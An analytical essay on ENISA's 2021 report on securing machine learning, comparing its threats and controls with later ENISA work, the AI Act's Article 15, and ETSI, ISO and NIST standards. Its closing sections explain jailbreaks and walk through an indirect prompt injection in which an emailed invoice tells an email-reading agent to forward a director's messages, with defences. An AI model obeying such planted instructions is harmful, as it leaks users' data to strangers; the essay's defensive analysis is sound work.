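The 2025 results bear out ENISA's caveat about backdoors and support its advice that the extra data come from reliable sources. ENISA gives less detail on how to enlarge the dataset. It names only data augmentation, which usually means making altered copies of existing examples, and augmenting a poisoned dataset this way also copies the poisoned examples.

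### Controls for confidentiality

Differential privacy differs from the other techniques because it comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds against any attacker, including one who knows exactly how the defence works. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of models it might produce:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

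Here ε limits how much one record can affect the outcome, and δ is an allowance, usually tiny, for exceeding that limit. Neither is related to the changes to images above. Developers usually cap each example's influence on each training step and add random noise.

The strength of differential privacy's guarantee depends heavily on ε. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a person's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise that to at most 52.5% if ε is 0.1, 88% if ε is 2, and 99.995% if ε is 10. ENISA asks for differential privacy "to a sufficient degree" but suggests no value for ε, so a team could follow the advice and get almost no guaranteed protection.

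ENISA warns that differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's performance, and that is still true. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start, using an ε of 2. Google reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers single passages of 1,024 tokens, so the model can still learn a fact that appears in many of them. The loss in performance may be worth accepting for a hospital's classifier, but few companies would sell a language model that is five years behind.

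Returning only the predicted class, without its probability, is a simpler control, but attackers can still infer whether an example was in the training data. Such membership inference attacks usually exploit the model's unusual confidence on its training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) instead measured how much an input could be altered before the predicted class changed, because a model's answers tend to be more stable on examples from its training data. This worked about as well as attacks that use the probabilities. Of the defences tested, only differential privacy and strong regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, were effective.

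ENISA doesn't cite this paper, but it rightly warns that attackers often need very little information and may get past the control by sending more queries. A cap on queries, which ENISA's list lacks, would therefore complement this control well.

Federated learning has a similar gap. Each server's data stays on that server, but the servers still exchange model updates, and Zhu, Liu and Han showed in 2019 that an attacker who sees those updates can sometimes reconstruct the training images. ENISA says only that the technique helps to preserve privacy.

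### ENISA's three warnings

ENISA anticipated much of this criticism. It concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and that adaptive attackers may bypass some controls, though controls can "raise the bar". It adds that researchers don't generally evaluate these controls in a standardised way, and that using them often means trading performance for security.

The claim that these controls make attacks harder is partly fair. Metzen's detector stopped nearly all the simple attacks, and an attacker who has only a ready-made tool may give up. Athalye and colleagues also assumed an attacker with full access to the model, which many real attackers lack. But the tests with secret detectors showed that a control can add very little difficulty.

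ENISA doesn't say which controls the first warning applies to. By 2021, adversarial training had withstood determined attacks, while attacks on random resizing had reduced accuracy to 0%, yet Annex C presents the two controls in the same way. A project team with a limited budget needs to know the difference. ENISA could have provided this information, at least for distillation and detectors, from papers in its own bibliography.

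The second warning was accurate, since developers did test their defences in different ways, and ENISA was right to ask for common benchmarks. But work on such benchmarks had already begun. RobustBench dates from 2020, and ENISA's bibliography includes both the paper that introduced RobustBench's standard set of attacks and a paper on a benchmark for poisoning. The annexes don't cite either paper beside any control.

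The report is strongest on the trade-off between security and performance, because it ties its warnings to particular controls. Besides its warning about differential privacy, it notes that altering inputs can worsen results on normal ones, and that more explainable models may be easier to attack. However, it gives no figures and doesn't mention how adversarial training affects performance, though this is the evasion defence a team would have most reason to choose.

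## What ENISA, EU law and standards bodies did next

ENISA seems never to have revised "Securing Machine Learning Algorithms", so the report's threats and controls still date from 2021. ENISA's web page *Artificial Intelligence and Next Gen Technologies* lists AI reports from 2023 and 2024 but no new edition, and Spain's AI regulator was still citing the 2021 version in December 2025. ENISA put its later work into new publications, while lawmakers and standards bodies dealt with many of the same attacks in their own documents.

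Earlier, in February 2021, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published a related study, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*. It covered a single application and ways to mislead it, such as putting stickers on a stop sign or paint on the road. The December report covered all applications but didn't examine any of them in detail.

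### The standards report of March 2023

*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, written for ENISA by Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), surveys published and planned standards to see how well they would support the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft. It cites the 2021 report as the source of its lifecycle approach, an explanation of explainability, and part of a table of attacks, which also draws on a white paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

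The table sorts attacks by what they damage. Oracle attacks and leaks of a model's parameters threaten confidentiality, evasion and poisoning threaten integrity, and denial of service threatens availability. Security teams already sort ordinary threats this way, so they may find the table easier to use than the 2021 list.

Bezombes and colleagues argue that AI is essentially software, so general standards such as ISO 27001 can reduce many of its risks if somebody explains how to apply them. For example, a quality standard may require protection against "data manipulation" without mentioning that poisoning is a form of it. The bank team in the earlier fraud example had this problem with ENISA's advice about network connections, which came with no guidance on applying it to labels.

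They also point out where this approach falls short. An ISO 27001 certificate covers an organisation, so it doesn't show that any particular model is hard to fool. Developers often can't trace where their data and borrowed components came from. Some systems keep learning from live data, which is hard to check in real time. Research on evasion and poisoning was still too unsettled to standardise fully, partly because results were often not comparable, a complaint ENISA had also made in 2021.

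### The framework of June 2023

Polemi and Praça's starting point in *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023) was that neither of ENISA's two earlier studies fully covers the AI lifecycle from concept to decommissioning, the infrastructure around a system, or its supply chain. That is a fair criticism of the 2021 report, because ENISA deliberately excluded threats to infrastructure and dropped the business phases of the lifecycle.

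Polemi and Praça's framework has three layers. An organisation first secures the computers and networks that host its AI, then adds practices specific to AI, then adds practices specific to its sector, such as health or energy. For the second layer, they took the lifecycle from the 2020 survey and the machine learning threats from the 2021 report. They kept five of the report's six threats and no longer listed oracle attacks separately.

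ENISA had acknowledged in 2021 that oracle attacks could count as a form of disclosure, so merging the two makes some sense. But the controls Polemi and Praça recommend against disclosure, access control and federated learning, don't stop a paying customer from copying a model by querying it. Their discussion of controls leaves out the two that the 2021 report had matched with oracle attacks, less informative outputs and differential privacy.

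The summary also omits ENISA's earlier warning about backdoors where Polemi and Praça advise enlarging the training dataset "as much as possible" to resist poisoning.

Unlike the 2021 report, they treat bias and unfairness as threats, and recommend that organisations reassess risks throughout a system's life because AI systems change. They also include a survey that found low readiness among the national authorities that would monitor and enforce cybersecurity requirements for AI.

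The two 2023 reports differ on standards. Polemi and Praça wrote that AI security needed guidelines and tools but no new standards. Three months earlier, Bezombes and colleagues had found several gaps, including the lack of an adequate standard for the competence of people who audit and test AI systems. The second view seems more accurate, since standards bodies have since written new standards for AI security.

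### Case studies and certification

The 2021 report recommended assessing the risks of particular uses, because no single set of controls suits every system. ENISA published two case studies alongside the framework, one on forecasting demand on electricity grids and one on diagnosis from medical images. According to the European Commission, both found that security and privacy matter equally, and that each application needs its own balance between them and functionality.

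The studies appear to meet only part of the request. They examine AI security in a real setting, but a risk assessment also has to estimate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, and the Commission mentions no such estimates in its account. Two examples would also be of little help to a bank or a car maker. In 2025, ENISA's own advisers were still asking for an open library of use cases showing how to manage risk and apply controls.

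ENISA's research agenda, published in the same set, identified five research needs. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks* reports that one was for test beds. These were meant for AI tools that defend computer systems, so they wouldn't supply the common benchmarks that the 2021 report had called for, which were for defences that protect AI.

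Certification could have let buyers check whether a system implemented ENISA's controls. Under the draft AI Act, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme would be presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covered them. In 2023, ENISA announced in *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* that it was examining whether such a scheme for AI was needed and feasible. One of the cases it used was a private clinic that buys access to a cloud platform and trains a model there on its patients' X-rays.

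In the ENISA slides *AI and Cybersecurity*, Pascu (2025) promised a paper on certification strategies in early 2025 and listed retraining among the challenges. Retraining produces a different version of the model from the one evaluators tested. A clinic that retrained its model every month would need either a new evaluation each time or a certificate that covered its training process.

### ENISA's change of focus

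ENISA divides AI and cybersecurity into three parts: protecting AI, using AI for defence, and attackers' use of AI. The 2021 report is about protecting AI. ENISA has since shifted its attention towards attackers' use of it.

In June 2025 the ENISA Advisory Group, a body of outside experts whose opinions don't bind the agency, asked ENISA to do more about the security of AI systems. In *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI*, Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) called for a practical guide to securing these systems, minimum security standards for different types of system, and measurable criteria for judging them. They named prompt injection among the weaknesses that need special attention. Oddly, their paper cites the 2020 survey but not the 2021 report, the closest thing ENISA has to the guide they wanted. They may have thought the report out of date or too general, though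 they don't say so.

ENISA (2026) set out its priorities in July in *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*. ENISA's main concern is that advanced models can find and exploit weaknesses in ordinary software faster than organisations can fix them. One industry representative told ENISA that their organisation's count of catalogued vulnerabilities rose from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day once it used the newest AI tools.

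The paper mentions model poisoning, warns that attackers are compromising the AI supply chain, and describes AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, as a critical new point of attack. But it doesn't list threats to models or matching controls, and it doesn't cite the 2021 report.

ENISA kept to the same theme in November with a new report on what AI does for attackers and defenders, which Euronews covered in *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, reported that ENISA had rated the threat level in the EU for 2025 and 2026 as "substantial" and named AI as one of the causes. The shift is understandable, given how quickly models have improved at hacking, but it has left the 2021 report without an obvious successor of the kind the advisers asked for.

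### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Article 15(5) requires them to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

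All four kinds of attack appear in the 2021 report. ENISA has no separate heading for model poisoning, but its definition of poisoning includes tampering with the model. Confidentiality attacks cover roughly what ENISA calls oracle attacks and disclosure. "Model flaws" is vague and could include many of ENISA's vulnerabilities.

This overlap doesn't show that ENISA influenced the law. The Commission's draft of April 2021, published eight months before the report, already included data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Lawmakers later added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks. They could have taken these from ENISA, but researchers had been writing about both for years, and the Act cites no source.

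Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to the cybersecurity part of Article 15 and listed the 2021 report among its sources, along with the 2020 survey and the 2023 standards report. AESIA asks companies to identify their assets, find the vulnerabilities, apply controls and check periodically that the controls work. This is close to ENISA's method, although AESIA doesn't specify what it took from which source.

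AESIA's list of threats is more detailed than ENISA's in places. It splits oracle attacks into those that seek training data and those that copy the model. It also includes side-channel attacks, which ENISA's list lacks. In these, an attacker learns about a model from physical signs such as its power consumption or response time.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for providers of high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

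The delay did not apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks. ENISA notes that these rules have applied since August 2025 and that fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover are possible from August 2026.

### The new standards

Article 15 sets goals and leaves the methods to technical standards. If the Commission formally recognises a standard under the Act, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, are preparing a draft European standard, prEN 18282, to play this role for cybersecurity. Until it is final and recognised, companies have no official method for meeting Article 15(5). AESIA wrote its guide as a stopgap because the standards meant to support the Act were still awaiting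 approval in December 2025.

ETSI, the third official body, finished first, announcing EN 304 223 in January 2026 (ETSI, 2026). The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems across their lifecycle and addresses risks including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It doesn't cover academics who build systems only for research, according to the catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). Unlike the 2021 report, EN 304 223 states requirements, so a buyer can write it into a contract and check a supplier against it. But the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act, so meeting ETSI's standard doesn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

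ISO/IEC 27090 is more like ENISA's report. It gives international guidance on security threats to AI systems, their consequences, and how to detect and reduce them throughout the lifecycle. Bezombes and colleagues reported that it was at the preparatory stage in March 2023, and ISO later circulated it as a draft international standard. Because it is guidance, a company would use it to choose controls, much as it might use ENISA's annexes.

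The fourth document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), is a voluntary taxonomy of attacks and defences from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST first published it in January 2024 and finalised a new edition in 2025, with a restructured section on generative AI. Of the four, it is the most useful for checking ENISA's list, because it sets out the attacks one by one and was updated after chatbots came into wide use.

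### Threats missing from the 2021 report

NIST treats predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI. For predictive AI, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. ENISA's list compares well with NIST's on these attacks but has gaps on generative AI. The table compares the threats listed in each document.

| Threat | ENISA, 2021 | ENISA framework, 2023 | AI Act, Article 15(5) | NIST, 2025 |
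|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering with the model | Within poisoning | Within poisoning | Yes, for pre-trained components | Yes |
| Learning about the model or its data from its answers | Yes, as oracle attacks | Only as disclosure | Within confidentiality attacks | Yes, as privacy attacks |
| Compromised components | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes, as supply chain attacks |
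| Denial of service | Within failure | Within failure | Not named | Yes, as availability attacks |
| Jailbreaks | No | No | Not named | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection | No | No | Not named | Yes |
| Hijacking of AI agents | No | No | Not named | Yes |

The attacks listed in Article 15(5) of the Act are examples under a general duty to resist attackers, so a provider of a high-risk system couldn't disregard prompt injection just because the Act doesn't name it.

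A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, for instance by giving instructions for making a weapon. It fits badly into ENISA's list because the attacker is the user and the application may otherwise be working normally. The harm falls on third parties. NIST treats this kind of misuse as a separate attacker goal.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else. Suppose a company's AI agent can read and send email. A stranger emails an invoice containing an instruction to forward the finance director's last ten messages to an outside address. The agent receives this instruction as text, just as it receives its user's requests, and the model cannot reliably tell which text it should follow. If it follows the stranger's instruction, the stranger gets the messages without stealing a password.

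The evasion and disclosure entries in ENISA's annexes don't fit this attack well. A team would probably look under evasion first, but the invoice isn't a slightly altered version of a normal input, and adversarial training doesn't prepare a model for an attacker who can write as much as they like. Disclosure is a poor match because this agent had permission to read the messages and to send email.

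Restricting access rights, an ordinary control, helps most. ENISA wrote it with people in mind, but an agent that acts for the finance director may inherit all of the director's access, including much that it doesn't need to process invoices. NIST advises designers to assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed, and to limit what a model can do after reading untrusted material. In this example, one model could read the invoice and pass on only the amount, date and payee to a second model, which can send email but never receives the stranger's text.

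ENISA could hardly have included prompt injection in December 2021, since the attack only got its name in September 2022. Its June 2023 framework also leaves the attack out, which is harder to excuse. By then ChatGPT had been public for six months, and ENISA's director had already mentioned the spread of advanced chatbots when presenting the standards report that spring.
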